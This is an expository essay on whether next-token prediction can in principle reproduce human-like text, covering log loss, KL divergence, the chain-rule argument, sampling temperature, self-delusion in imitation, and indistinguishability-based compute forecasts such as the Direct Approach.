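# Whether next-token prediction can in principle reproduce human-like text: the Kolmogorov and universal-approximation arguments and their limits

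## What does it mean to say that predicting text is enough to write like a human?

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Developers make one by training a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, on a great deal of human writing. The network's only task in training is to predict what comes next, given the text so far. Some people argue that doing this well enough is all it takes to write like a human. If the predictions matched the patterns of human writing at every point, they reason, then text drawn from those predictions piece by piece would have the same patterns, and nobody could tell the two apart.

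One version of the argument uses only the chain rule of probability. Another uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string or computes a given distribution. A third uses universal approximation theorems, according to which some network of a given kind can approximate any function in a wide class as closely as we like. Much of the disagreement about all three is over what "predicting", "enough" and "like a human" mean.

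### Tokens, log loss and sampling

A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts text into tokens, each of which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that the tokenizer of one small open model, OLMo 2 1B, has 100,278 distinct tokens, and that a token covers 4.79 characters on average in a large collection of web pages.

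Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to each of those tokens, given the tokens so far (the prefix). Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, write $q(y \mid s)$ for the probability that a model $q$ gives to token $y$ after prefix $s$. To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prefix, and repeats the process with the longer prefix. Five hundred rounds produce about a page. Commercial chatbots also go through post-training, a later stage that changes what they write, so the argument applies most directly to a base model, which developers have trained only to predict.

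The score in training is the log loss. Take a real document, look up the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, take minus the logarithm of each, and average. In symbols, for documents $x$ of $n$ tokens that follow the human distribution $p$:

$$L(q) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q(x_i \mid x_1 \dots x_{i-1})\right]$$

Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. The loss is zero for a token to which the model gave probability 1, one bit for a token at 1/2, and about ten bits for a token at 1/1000.

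A toy case shows what the score rewards. Suppose that after "She drank a cup of" human writers put "tea" three times in four and "coffee" one time in four, and never anything else. Even somebody who knows these frequencies exactly cannot predict the next word with certainty. Entropy measures the uncertainty that remains, and the formula for it comes from Claude Shannon, in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948):

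$$H(p) = -\tfrac34\log_2\tfrac34 - \tfrac14\log_2\tfrac14 \approx 0.811 \text{ bits}$$

Now take a model that gives each word probability 1/2. Its expected log loss on human text, also called the cross-entropy, is

$$H(p,q) = -\tfrac34\log_2\tfrac12 - \tfrac14\log_2\tfrac12 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution lies from the human one, averaged over human text:

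$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \tfrac34\log_2\frac{3/4}{1/2} + \tfrac14\log_2\frac{1/4}{1/2} \approx 0.189 \text{ bits}$$

The numbers add up: 0.811 + 0.189 = 1. This holds in general, because $-\log q = -\log p + \log(p/q)$, and averaging both sides over human text gives

$$\text{cross-entropy} = \text{entropy} + \text{KL divergence}$$

The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions agree, so a model reaches the lowest possible loss by matching the human frequencies exactly. Always predicting the most likely word gives a higher loss. A model that puts probability 1 on "tea" is right three times in four, but it never produces "coffee", and its log loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to what people write the other quarter of the time.

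Nobody knows the true frequencies for real text. A three-page prefix has usually occurred only once, so we can't count how often each continuation follows it, and "the human distribution" is partly an idealisation of how people would continue it. But researchers can measure a model's log loss, which by the identity is an upper bound on the entropy of human text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B had a loss of 2.56 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits) on 925 Reddit stories, or roughly one bit per character. The true entropy may be some way below this, since Scheibner and colleagues found that loss on web text was still falling slowly when models had some 10,000 characters of context.

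A model's excess loss is its log loss minus the entropy of human text, and it equals the KL divergence per token. It cannot be measured directly because the entropy is unknown. But the entropy cancels when we compare two models on the same text, so the difference between their losses equals the difference between their KL divergences per token. Cao and Vempala use this fact, which lets us tell which model is closer to human text without knowing how far either is from it.

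### Shannon's samples and Turing's game

Shannon treated written English as a source that emits symbols with probabilities that depend on the preceding symbols, and he built a series of imitations of it. The simplest picked letters with equal probability. Later ones used the real frequencies of letters, then of pairs and triples of letters, then of words, and then of pairs of words. He did this without a computer. For the letter-pair version, one opens a book at random, picks a letter, turns to another page, reads until that letter appears, writes down the letter after it, and repeats the procedure with the new letter. The letter-triple version produced near-words such as "grocid" and "pondenome". The word-pair version included "attack on an English writer that the character of this", which Shannon thought not at all unreasonable. He observed that the samples had reasonably English-like structure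 over about twice the range used to construct them, and concluded that a sufficiently complex process of this kind would represent a source satisfactorily.

That is an early form of the argument, but six short samples and an extrapolation are thin evidence for it. He stopped at pairs of words because the next stage would have taken an enormous amount of work.

Three years later, in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon measured how well people predict text. A subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, learning the right letter after each guess, and got 89 of 129 right. In a second version, the subject kept guessing until correct, and got 79 of 102 symbols on the first guess. Shannon used the frequencies of first guesses, second guesses and so on to derive bounds on the entropy of English. With about 100 letters of context, the bounds were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter,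 compared with 4.76 if all 27 symbols (the alphabet and the space) were equally likely. He warned of considerable sampling error, and the samples came from a single biography of Jefferson.

Scheibner and colleagues say that performance at this game is essentially the objective developers now use to train language models. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects that Shannon's player has to find the right letter, while a language model has to estimate probabilities, which is a different task. This is correct, as the all-tea model shows, but a small change in the rules resolves the problem. If players bet on the next letter instead of guessing it, their stakes serve as probabilities. Scheibner and colleagues note that betting also gives tighter bounds.

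*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) provides a test for when an imitation is good enough, which neither of Shannon's papers does. In the imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. The interrogator may ask about anything. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before.

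Turing assumed that the machine's best strategy would be to answer as a man naturally would. In one of his examples, the question is to add 34957 to 70764, and the answer, given after a pause of about 30 seconds, is 105621 rather than the correct 105721. Whether or not he intended the mistake, it fits this strategy, because a program that writes like a human has to make human mistakes at about the human rate. A good predictor of human text would do this too.

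### Three meanings of "human-like"

In the loosest sense, text is human-like if a casual reader finds it plausible. Shannon's ten words about the English writer nearly meet this standard. The standard varies with how closely the reader looks, so no theorem can be based on it.

In a stricter sense, writing like a human means producing text that a specified judge, either a person or an algorithm, cannot distinguish from human text. Cao and Vempala formalize the judge as a function that takes a prefix and the next $k$ tokens and returns 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between how often it returns 1 on the model's continuations and on human ones. Text is indistinguishable, for a class of judges and a margin $\epsilon$, when no judge in the class has an advantage larger than $\epsilon$. Whether a model meets this standard depends heavily on the class. For example, a judge that looks at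 four tokens together can easily detect the output of a trigram model, which predicts each token from the two before it.

In the third sense, writing like a human means writing like one particular person. Shannon needed something like this for a thought experiment in which a second guesser reconstructs a passage from the first guesser's errors. This works only if the second guesser is an identical twin of the first, "mathematically, not just biologically identical". Predicting human text in general does not produce such a twin of anyone. In the terms of Shannon's earlier paper, a large body of writing is a mixed source, in which chance first picks one of many component sources and the text then continues in the manner of that component. A perfect predictor of the mixture writes like some person, but it writes like a particular person only to the extent that the prefix identifies them.

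Most of the mathematics concerns whether a specified judge can tell a model's text from human text. By the chain rule, a perfect predictor's text has the same distribution as human text, so no judge can tell them apart. How low the loss must be, and whether small errors build up in long outputs, can't be determined without specifying a judge, a length and a margin. Kolmogorov complexity and universal approximation concern how closely a program or network can match a distribution, and showing what a judge could detect takes a further argument. For limits on computation per token, the relevant judge is one who checks answers. For training, the question is whether the procedure can reach the same standard with a feasible amount of data. The question of how much information human text contains concerns imitating one person, since most people leave little writing behind. Tests of current systems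 use judges ranging from casual readers to determined examiners. Inferring competence or thought from outputs requires a judge who probes at least as thoroughly as Turing's.

### Four claims and five kinds of doubt

The claim that predicting text is enough may mean any of four things. One is the existence claim, that some predictor comes close to the human distribution. This claim alone is easy to satisfy. A table listing the right probabilities after every possible prefix of 100 tokens would qualify, though with OLMo's vocabulary it would have about $10^{500}$ rows. The claim becomes interesting when the predictor must be a program or network of reasonable size and speed. Turing raised this kind of question when he asked whether there are "imaginable computers which would do well", leaving aside the machines of his day.

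The low-loss claim is that any model whose excess loss is small enough writes text that a stated judge cannot tell from human text. The learnability claim is that a training procedure can reach such a model with feasible data and computation. This does not follow from the model's existence. Cao and Vempala note that even if an indistinguishable network of bounded size exists, finding one might be intractable. The final claim is that matching human outputs would show human competence or thought. People can agree on every fact about the outputs and still disagree about this claim. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, describes people who believe that language models have passed Turing's test but disagree about whether one can infer signs of intelligence from that.

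*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) uses the theory of computation to sort doubts about language models into five kinds. The right-hand column below matches each kind to the claim it most directly challenges.

| Kind of doubt | What the sceptic holds about human-level language generation | Claim under threat |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No Turing machine can do it, so no language model can | Existence |
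| Intractable | A machine could do it, but only at infeasible cost | Existence, under a limit on computation |
| Unlearnable | It is feasible to compute, but no language model can learn it from a feasible amount of data | Learnability |
| Not representable | Language models lack the capacity for it | Existence, for networks of this kind |
| Category error | It is not a computational process at all | Existence, or what matching outputs would show |

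Roger Penrose's argument from Gödel's incompleteness theorems, in its direct form, belongs under uncomputability. Guerzhoy reads the phrase "stochastic parrots" as comparing language models to simple models of short word sequences, which lack the capacity to add two arbitrary integers, and so places it under representation. A newspaper essay by Noam Chomsky and two co-authors contains arguments of three kinds. The worry that low average loss might not be enough, for instance because errors accumulate as the output gets longer, doesn't clearly fit any of the five rows.

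Guerzhoy's main finding is that surprisingly many sceptical arguments are about learnability, including some that look like claims about what is possible at all. One of his examples is Yann LeCun's argument that language models lack world models. Another is Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's 2020 prediction that completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, beyond any model trained purely on text. GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, could do such sums. In Guerzhoy's reading, the prediction was a claim about what a model can learn from text, and more training refuted it.

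The finding depends on how Guerzhoy interprets sceptics' claims. When a sceptic says that language models do not encode some mechanism, Guerzhoy by default treats this as a claim about learnability, because universal approximation theorems suggest that networks can represent a very wide range of mechanisms. A sceptic who doubts that the theorems apply to real networks of realistic size could fairly reject that classification. Classifying an argument as one about learnability does not settle it either. By Guerzhoy's own account, even the arguments that he can state precisely are far from proof, usually because cognitive science is not developed enough to supply the premises, or because results about the hardest cases of a problem do not settle the average case.

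## Why would a perfect predictor of human text produce human-like text?

Whatever one thinks about whether training could ever find a perfect predictor of human text, it is easy to prove what such a predictor would write. The proof needs only the chain rule of probability. For a document $x$ made of tokens $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_n$,

$$p(x) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)\,\cdots\,p(x_n \mid x_1 \dots x_{n-1})$$

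Each factor is the probability that a document begins with the first $i$ tokens of $x$, divided by the probability that it begins with the first $i-1$. When we multiply these ratios, everything cancels except $p(x)$. *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (2025) treats the end of the text as one more token to predict, so the same formula works for documents of different lengths.

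Sampling draws each token in turn with these probabilities, so it produces the document $x$ with probability $p(x)$. Sampling token by token therefore samples directly from the joint distribution (Karan and Du, 2025, *Reasoning with Sampling*). If the next-token probabilities are exactly right, the model produces every document as often as it occurs in human text, and no judge can tell the model's documents from human ones better than chance.

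### Four documents

Suppose people only ever write four documents: "tea please" with probability 0.3, "tea thanks" with 0.1, "coffee please" with 0.2 and "coffee thanks" with 0.4. Then 0.4 of documents begin with "tea" and 0.6 with "coffee", and the probabilities of the next word are

$$p(\text{please} \mid \text{tea}) = \frac{0.3}{0.4} = \frac34, \qquad p(\text{please} \mid \text{coffee}) = \frac{0.2}{0.6} = \frac13$$

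with "thanks" taking the remaining 1/4 and 2/3. A program that knows only these next-word probabilities writes "tea please" with probability 0.4 × 3/4 = 0.3, "tea thanks" with 0.4 × 1/4 = 0.1, "coffee please" with 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 and "coffee thanks" with 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4. Those are the probabilities we started with.

Cao and Vempala describe this as a one-to-one correspondence between language models and distributions over texts. They add that computing next-token probabilities from document probabilities requires summing over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. So the right next-token probabilities could be enough to produce human-like text, but a machine might still be unable to compute them.

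### Why the loss singles out the true distribution

The KL divergence between human documents and a model's documents is zero only when the two distributions are equal, a standard fact that Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, uses in an account of what machine learning models compute. The proof is short. For any positive number $t$, $\ln t \le t - 1$, with equality only at $t = 1$. Put $t = q(x)/p(x)$ and average over human documents:

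$$-D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{x:\,p(x)>0} p(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)} \;\le\; \sum_{x:\,p(x)>0} \big(q(x) - p(x)\big) \;\le\; 0$$

The divergence is infinite if $q$ gives zero probability to a document that people do write, and it is zero only if $q(x)$ equals $p(x)$ for every document that people write. Those probabilities add up to 1, so $q$ must give zero probability to all other documents. Therefore only the true distribution over documents reaches the minimum log loss.

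Training scores tokens, though, and the claim is about documents. The chain rule connects them. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over human text gives

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<i}\sim p}\Big[D\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x_{<i})\big)\Big]$$

where $x_{<i}$ is the prefix before token $i$. The document-level divergence is the sum of the expected per-token divergences, with nothing left over for long-range structure such as plot or argument. Any failure of long-range structure has to show up as a wrong probability for some token after some prefix.

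In the example, a model could get the first word right but ignore it when choosing the next, giving "please" and "thanks" 1/2 each. Counting words would not reveal the mistake, because 40% of the model's documents would begin with "tea" and half would end with "please", just as in human text. But the model would write the four documents with probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3, and the mistake would raise its loss. Its divergence is zero at the first word, 0.189 bits after "tea" and 0.082 bits after "coffee", so the weighted sum is 0.4 × 0.189 + 0.6 × 0.082 ≈ 0.125 bits. Computing the divergence directly from the four document probabilities gives the same result.

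The average in the formula includes only prefixes that people wrote, not ones the model generated. This makes no difference for a perfect predictor, because the prefixes it generates have the same distribution as human ones. But an imperfect predictor may generate prefixes that the average doesn't include.

### Is there one distribution of human text?

All of this assumes that human text has a probability distribution $p$, and it may not have one. *Unsupervised Language Acquisition* quotes a 1966 complaint by Chomsky about a colleague who spoke of the probability of a sentence as though it had empirical meaning. Chomsky argued that if probability is relative frequency, almost no normal sentence can be shown to have a probability other than zero. *Similarity-Based Approaches to Natural Language Processing* gives the example "Grill doctoral candidates", which is a reasonable thing to say, but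 a method that only counts strings gives it probability zero if it is missing from the sample.

*A Theory of Machine Learning* (2024) accepts the frequency reading anyway. It treats the words and word sequences that humans have used up to a given date as a finite corpus, and defines the true probability of a sentence as whatever one calculates from that corpus. If we extend this definition to whole documents, $p$ certainly exists, but the argument becomes nearly empty, because the perfect predictor only copies existing human text. Once a prefix is long enough to occur in only one document, the predictor gives probability 1 to the rest of that document.

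The usual reply to Chomsky is that probability can mean a degree of uncertainty rather than a frequency. *Generative Linguistics, Large Language Models, and the Social Nature of Scientific Success* (2025) adds that language models have never estimated probabilities by counting whole sentences, because that would be hopeless. This explains how a model can give a sensible probability to a new sentence, but not what that probability is an estimate of. Theorists mostly settle this by assuming an answer. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), for instance, treats every training document as an independent draw from one fixed distribution, while conceding that real text changes over time, contains duplicates and is not drawn independently.

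The chain rule holds for every distribution, so the proof works whether we choose English web pages from 2010 or everything that people might have written last year. But the choice determines what "perfect" means. A judge could immediately tell the output of a perfect predictor of 2010 text from this year's newspapers. The proof shows only that a perfect predictor of a given distribution writes text indistinguishable from that distribution's text.

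### A mixture of authors

Any realistic choice of $p$ is a mixed source of the kind Shannon described, with many writers in it. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) remarks that everyone's distribution over words is slightly different. If author $a$ contributes a share $w_a$ of the text and writes with distribution $p_a$, then $p(x) = \sum_a w_a\,p_a(x)$, and the next-token probabilities are

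$$p(x_i \mid x_{<i}) = \sum_a P(a \mid x_{<i})\; p_a(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

The predictor works out how likely each author is, given the text so far, and averages their habits with those weights.

The four documents could come from two people who write equally often. Ann always says "please" and orders tea six times in ten. Ben always says "thanks" and orders tea twice in ten. Mixing them half and half gives 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, as before. After "tea", the probability that Ann is writing is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.4 = 0.75, which is also the probability that the next word is "please". Each generated document is one that Ann or Ben could have written, but we can't choose a first word that guarantees Ann, because both people use both first words.

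As a text gets longer, the prefix usually leaves fewer possible writers, and the voice becomes more consistent. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) relays a description of the simulated writer as a weighted combination of all the agents consistent with the context so far. But each new document is a separate draw from the possible writers, so a judge who reads ten essays supposedly by the same author would notice that they aren't, unless the earlier essays stay in the prefix.

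A prefix leaves more than its author hidden. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) treats the probability of a string as the result of two hidden variables, the message and whether the string is grammatical. Chomsky's "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is improbable because hardly anyone has that message to convey, while a sentence with its verb missing may be improbable because people seldom drop verbs. A perfect predictor would produce both unusual messages and grammatical errors as rarely as they occur in human text.

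### Temperature and truncation

The proof assumes that the program samples from the learned probabilities unchanged, but in practice people often adjust them first. The most common adjustment is temperature, which *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) defines as raising each next-token probability to the power $1/t$ and rescaling so that the results add up to 1. The probabilities stay the same at $t = 1$. Lowering $t$ below 1 shifts probability from less likely tokens to more likely ones, and at $t = 0$ the choice is deterministic.

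At temperature 1/2 in the example, we square each next-word probability and rescale. "Coffee" goes from 0.6 to 0.692, "please" after "tea" from 0.75 to 0.9, and "thanks" after "coffee" from 0.667 to 0.8.

| Document | Human text | Temperature 1/2, word by word | Document probabilities squared and rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| tea please | 0.300 | 0.277 | 0.300 |
| tea thanks | 0.100 | 0.031 | 0.033 |
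| coffee please | 0.200 | 0.138 | 0.133 |
| coffee thanks | 0.400 | 0.554 | 0.533 |

A judge who says "machine" whenever the document is "coffee thanks" now has an advantage of 0.154, even though the underlying predictor is perfect.

Temperature rescales probabilities at every step, by an amount that depends on the prefix, so lowering it is different from sharpening the distribution over whole documents. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof. Karan and Du call equating the two a common misconception, which is why the last column is included. Here the squares of the next-word probabilities add up to 0.625 after "tea" and 0.556 after "coffee", so low temperature makes documents beginning with "tea" slightly less likely than whole-document sharpening would. The gap can be large. If "tea please" had probability 0.4 and the two coffee documents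 0.3 each, "tea please" would be the most likely document, yet a low temperature would favour "coffee" as the first word because the coffee documents have a combined probability of 0.6.

Developers can have good reasons to depart from the human distribution on purpose. Karan and Du built a sampler that approximates the sharpened document distribution. It repeatedly rewrites the text from a random point onwards and keeps or rejects the new version according to the probabilities of both versions. With small base models and no further training, it nearly matched a standard reinforcement-learning method on mathematics problems and beat it on some tasks outside that method's training domain. This sampler suits someone who wants correct answers but not someone who wants human-like text, because people also write improbable things, some of which are wrong.

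Truncation distorts the distribution more than temperature does. One common version keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, "thanks" can never follow "tea", so a document that makes up a tenth of human text never appears. The sampler's log loss on human text is infinite because it gives that document zero probability.

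### Prompts that nobody would write

Suppose a user types "juice". No document in the example begins that way, so the human probability of each next word is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The loss doesn't constrain the prediction either, because it weights the divergence at each prefix by that prefix's human probability, which is zero for "juice". One predictor might continue with "please" and another with a string of obscenities. If both match the human distribution on every prefix that does occur, including "tea" and "coffee", both have exactly the minimum loss, however large the divergence between them after "juice". A perfect predictor never generates "juice" itself, so the problem arises only when somebody else supplies the prefix.

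In *Position*, Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this with an artificial language that has two rules: each string contains equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a follows a b. They trained a transformer (the kind of network behind current language models) on such strings, then gave it prompts that already broke the second rule, such as "abaa". It still matched the counts 43.7% of the time, averaged over 20 training runs. They then trained two more models with an extra training signal, one to encourage this behaviour and one to discourage it. All three reached the same minimal test loss but differed widely in how often they matched the counts. The loss doesn't determine the behaviour, so Reizinger and colleagues attribute the 43.7% to inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training procedure to favour some solutions over others that fit equally well.

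A real model never outputs a probability of exactly zero, as Fortnow points out, because softmax, the function that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, doesn't allow it. This only guarantees that the model will continue any prompt somehow. Human text may also give every string a nonzero probability, since somebody could type any string by accident. In that case, every prompt has a unique correct distribution of continuations in principle, but getting it right for very rare prompts barely affects the loss. If a prompt begins one human document in a trillion, a predictor that is off by 20 bits there adds only $2 \times 10^{-11}$ bits per document to its average loss. Reizinger and colleagues prove a version of this for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. In a simplified model of text, they start from a distribution that has this ability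 and construct another that fails on sufficiently long prompts, even though the KL divergence between the two can be made as small as desired.

The chain-rule proof covers a judge who takes prefixes from human text, but Turing's interrogator can type anything. A person would still reply to a bizarre message in some characteristic way, and a distribution over existing kinds of documents may not include that reply.

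### When a model's own words become evidence

A different problem arises when the prefix mixes the model's own words with information from outside. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. Each box is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows which box has the prize and always opens that one. We train a predictor on records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

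As a predictor it is flawless. It gives each box probability 1/2, and once it sees the expert open box 1 it predicts a prize with certainty, because the expert is never wrong. Now let the model choose the box. It picks one at random, its own choice goes into the prefix, and it again predicts a prize with certainty:

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{box 1}) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize} \mid do(\text{box 1})) = \tfrac12$$

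The notation $do(\cdot)$ marks an action set from outside, which therefore carries no information about its usual causes. The expert's choice was evidence about the prize because the prize's location caused it. The location didn't cause the model's choice, so the right answer is 1/2. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating the model's own choice as evidence a self-delusion.

This is consistent with the chain rule. If the model writes the whole record itself, including what was in the box, then "opened box 1, found the prize" is exactly what the expert's records look like, and no judge could tell the difference. The model has to condition on its own words to write a coherent document. The same is true in conversation when the other party knows nothing about the hidden author except what the transcript reveals. A model that has told Turing's interrogator it is 34 years old should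 keep to that age. Problems arise when the outside party's contribution depends on facts the human author would have known, such as what is really in the box or on the menu. Douglas and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses "Maxwell" as the author of a research paper. People who name an author have usually looked, so the model treats the name it wrote as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper, and builds on its guess.

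For language models, Ortega and colleagues write $\theta$ for whatever the human writer knows or intends and the model can't see. Suppose a user supplies words $x_1$ and $x_3$ and the model supplies $x_2$. Ordinary prediction weighs each possible $\theta$ by

$$P(\theta)\,P(x_1 \mid \theta)\,P(x_2 \mid \theta, x_1)\,P(x_3 \mid \theta, x_1, x_2)$$

and the correction is to drop the factor $P(x_2 \mid \theta, x_1)$, since the model produced $x_2$ without knowing $\theta$. They also simulated a choice among five slot machines, imitating an expert who usually picks the best one. Over 20 rounds, ordinary conditioning settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. With the correction, all three runs explored more and were mostly choosing the best machine by the end. Three runs apiece only illustrate the effect, but the mathematics doesn't depend on them.

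Current models show something similar. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) injected errors into models' records of their own earlier turns and found that accuracy at turn 100 fell as the error rate rose, even in larger models. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), more than 75% of seven open models' wrong answers to hard multiple-choice questions repeated a mistake already in the context. Some of this may not be self-delusion, because some of the repeated mistakes came from the user, and a perfect predictor should assign a higher probability to errors that follow other errors, since careless authors write both. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) adds that earlier tests injected histories without a corresponding environment, so they could not separate the effect of an error's record from the effect of the changes the error made to the world.

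Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy in which the model acts, its action is added to the history, and an expert who knows $\theta$ then reveals what they would have done at that point. The loss depends on the probability that the model gave to the expert's action. At convergence, this teaches the model to treat its own past actions as interventions. However, the method requires an expert to be available during training. Recorded text can't replace the expert, because it doesn't show how the writer would have continued after the model departs from the record. More data doesn't help, because the hidden $\theta$ is missing from all of it. Ortega and colleagues left the case of recorded data open, but said that the delusion should be negligible wherever the visible context already reveals most of what the writer knew. Later work on imitation has widened the setting. For example, *Learning Optimal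 and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) allows hidden variables that change over time and that the expert only partly knows.

Douglas and colleagues argue that retraining a model on the results of its own actions removes the delusion without an expert. They prove this for an idealised decision problem and check it on simple games. They also find a related fault involving the mixture of authors. In one game, a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time whatever follows, and everything else loses. Among players who choose at random, two thirds of the winners open with a heart, so a predictor asked to continue a winning game favours a heart too. It would have played the remaining diamonds correctly, but it judges the chance of winning after an opening diamond by how the average player in its data would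 continue. Retraining reduces this fault too, but the resulting model no longer predicts what the original players would do.

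## How accurate must a predictor be before a judge cannot tell its text from a human's?

Every real model has some excess loss, so a judge who knows both distributions and can read without limit will eventually tell the model's text from human text. The number of tokens this takes depends on the size of the excess loss. To work it out, we can treat the judge as running a sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald analysed in 1945. After each token, the judge either gives a verdict or reads another.

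### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a fair coin decides whether the text comes from the human distribution $p$ or the model $q$. By Bayes' rule, after $n$ tokens the odds that a human wrote it are the probability of those tokens under $p$ divided by their probability under $q$. Taking logarithms turns this into a running total:

$$\ln(\text{odds}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln\frac{p(x_i \mid x_{<i})}{q(x_i \mid x_{<i})}$$

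The judge stops when the odds reach $r$ to 1 in either direction, which means when the total reaches $+\ln r$ or $-\ln r$. On human text, the average step is the KL divergence per token, which is the excess loss. At that pace, covering the distance $\ln r$ takes about

$$n \approx \frac{\ln r}{\text{excess loss}}$$

tokens. Halving the excess loss doubles the length.

In the tea-drinker example, human writers put "tea" three times in four, and the model puts it half the time. Each "tea" adds ln 1.5 ≈ 0.405 to the total, and each "coffee" subtracts ln 2 ≈ 0.693. On human sentences the average step is 0.131 nats (the 0.189 bits from before), so a judge needs about 18 sentences on average to reach odds of 10 to 1, a total of 2.303. The number varies widely, because the total after 18 sentences has a standard deviation of about 2.0. A judge who saw six teas in a row would already have reached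 those odds, while others would still be undecided long after 18 sentences.

The rule is approximate in two ways. First, at 10 to 1, one verdict in eleven is wrong, so the average finishing point is (10/11 − 1/11) × 2.303 ≈ 1.88, and the judge needs about 14 sentences instead of 18. Second, when the text comes from the model, the average step is $D(q\,\|\,p)$, which swaps the two distributions and which training doesn't measure. The swap hardly matters in the tea example, where it gives 0.144 nats.

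### The Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, built a forecast on this rule. Epoch, the AI research institute where they worked, called their method the Direct Approach. They wanted to know how much computation would be enough to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Their premise, which needs its own argument, was that a model is at least as competent as the people it imitates if nobody can tell its work from theirs. The converse is false, since a program can play Go superbly without playing like a human. The computation needed to train a model whose work nobody can tell from a human's is therefore an upper bound on the computation needed to train an equally competent one.

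A model's k-performance is the average number of samples (tokens, in the case of writing) that a judge needs to tell the model reliably from a human expert. For example, if a chess grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognise a program, and almost every game ends before then, the program should play about as well as a grandmaster.

People are not ideal judges, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide each step of the running total by a constant, the slowdown factor. A judge with a slowdown of 10 needs ten times as many tokens as an ideal one. Barnett and Besiroglu also mention a judge who notices only a tenth of the evidence but weighs it correctly, which gives the same expected length.

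To connect all this with computation, they used the Chinchilla scaling law. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had trained over 400 models in 2022, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion training tokens, and fitted a formula to the results:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the irreducible loss, which remains however large $N$ and $D$ become. If $E$ is the entropy of human text, the other two terms are the excess loss. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations (FLOP). With the best split between parameters and data, the excess loss is proportional to the total computation raised to the power $-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$, which is about −0.154 for the published values $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$.

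Colleagues at Epoch supplied guesses for the two remaining inputs, the slowdown and the required length. Their 15th and 85th percentiles were 9.85 and 289 for the slowdown, and 3,129 and 141,714 tokens for the length, which they based loosely on scientific papers. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are a slowdown of about 53 and a length of about 21,000 tokens. At 90% confidence, these imply an excess loss of about 0.0056 nats per token and roughly $10^{34}$ FLOP. The resulting distribution was so wide that part of it fell below $10^{25}$ FLOP, the size of the largest training runs of the time, so Barnett and Besiroglu had to correct it to account for transformative AI not having arrived.

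### GPT-4 and the 200-year research paper

*Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* (Liu, 2024) applies the formula to GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't published the model's training computation, but a common estimate is $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, for which the Chinchilla law gives an excess loss of about 0.14 nats per token. An ideal judge then needs ln 10 / 0.14 ≈ 16 tokens, or one sentence, to reach 10 to 1 odds. A human judge who is ten times slower would need about 160 tokens, or a full paragraph.

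Doubling that length means halving the excess loss, which, with an exponent of 0.154, takes $2^{1/0.154}$ ≈ 90 times the computation. For comparison, Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* estimates that the steps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4 each took about 70 times the computation. A scientific paper of 4,000 words is 27 times as long as the 150 words that Liu allows GPT-4, so it would take two billion times GPT-4's computation. If GPT-4 cost ten million dollars, this would cost about 200 years of world output. Liu concluded that the first artificial general intelligence would almost certainly not be a scaled-up GPT.

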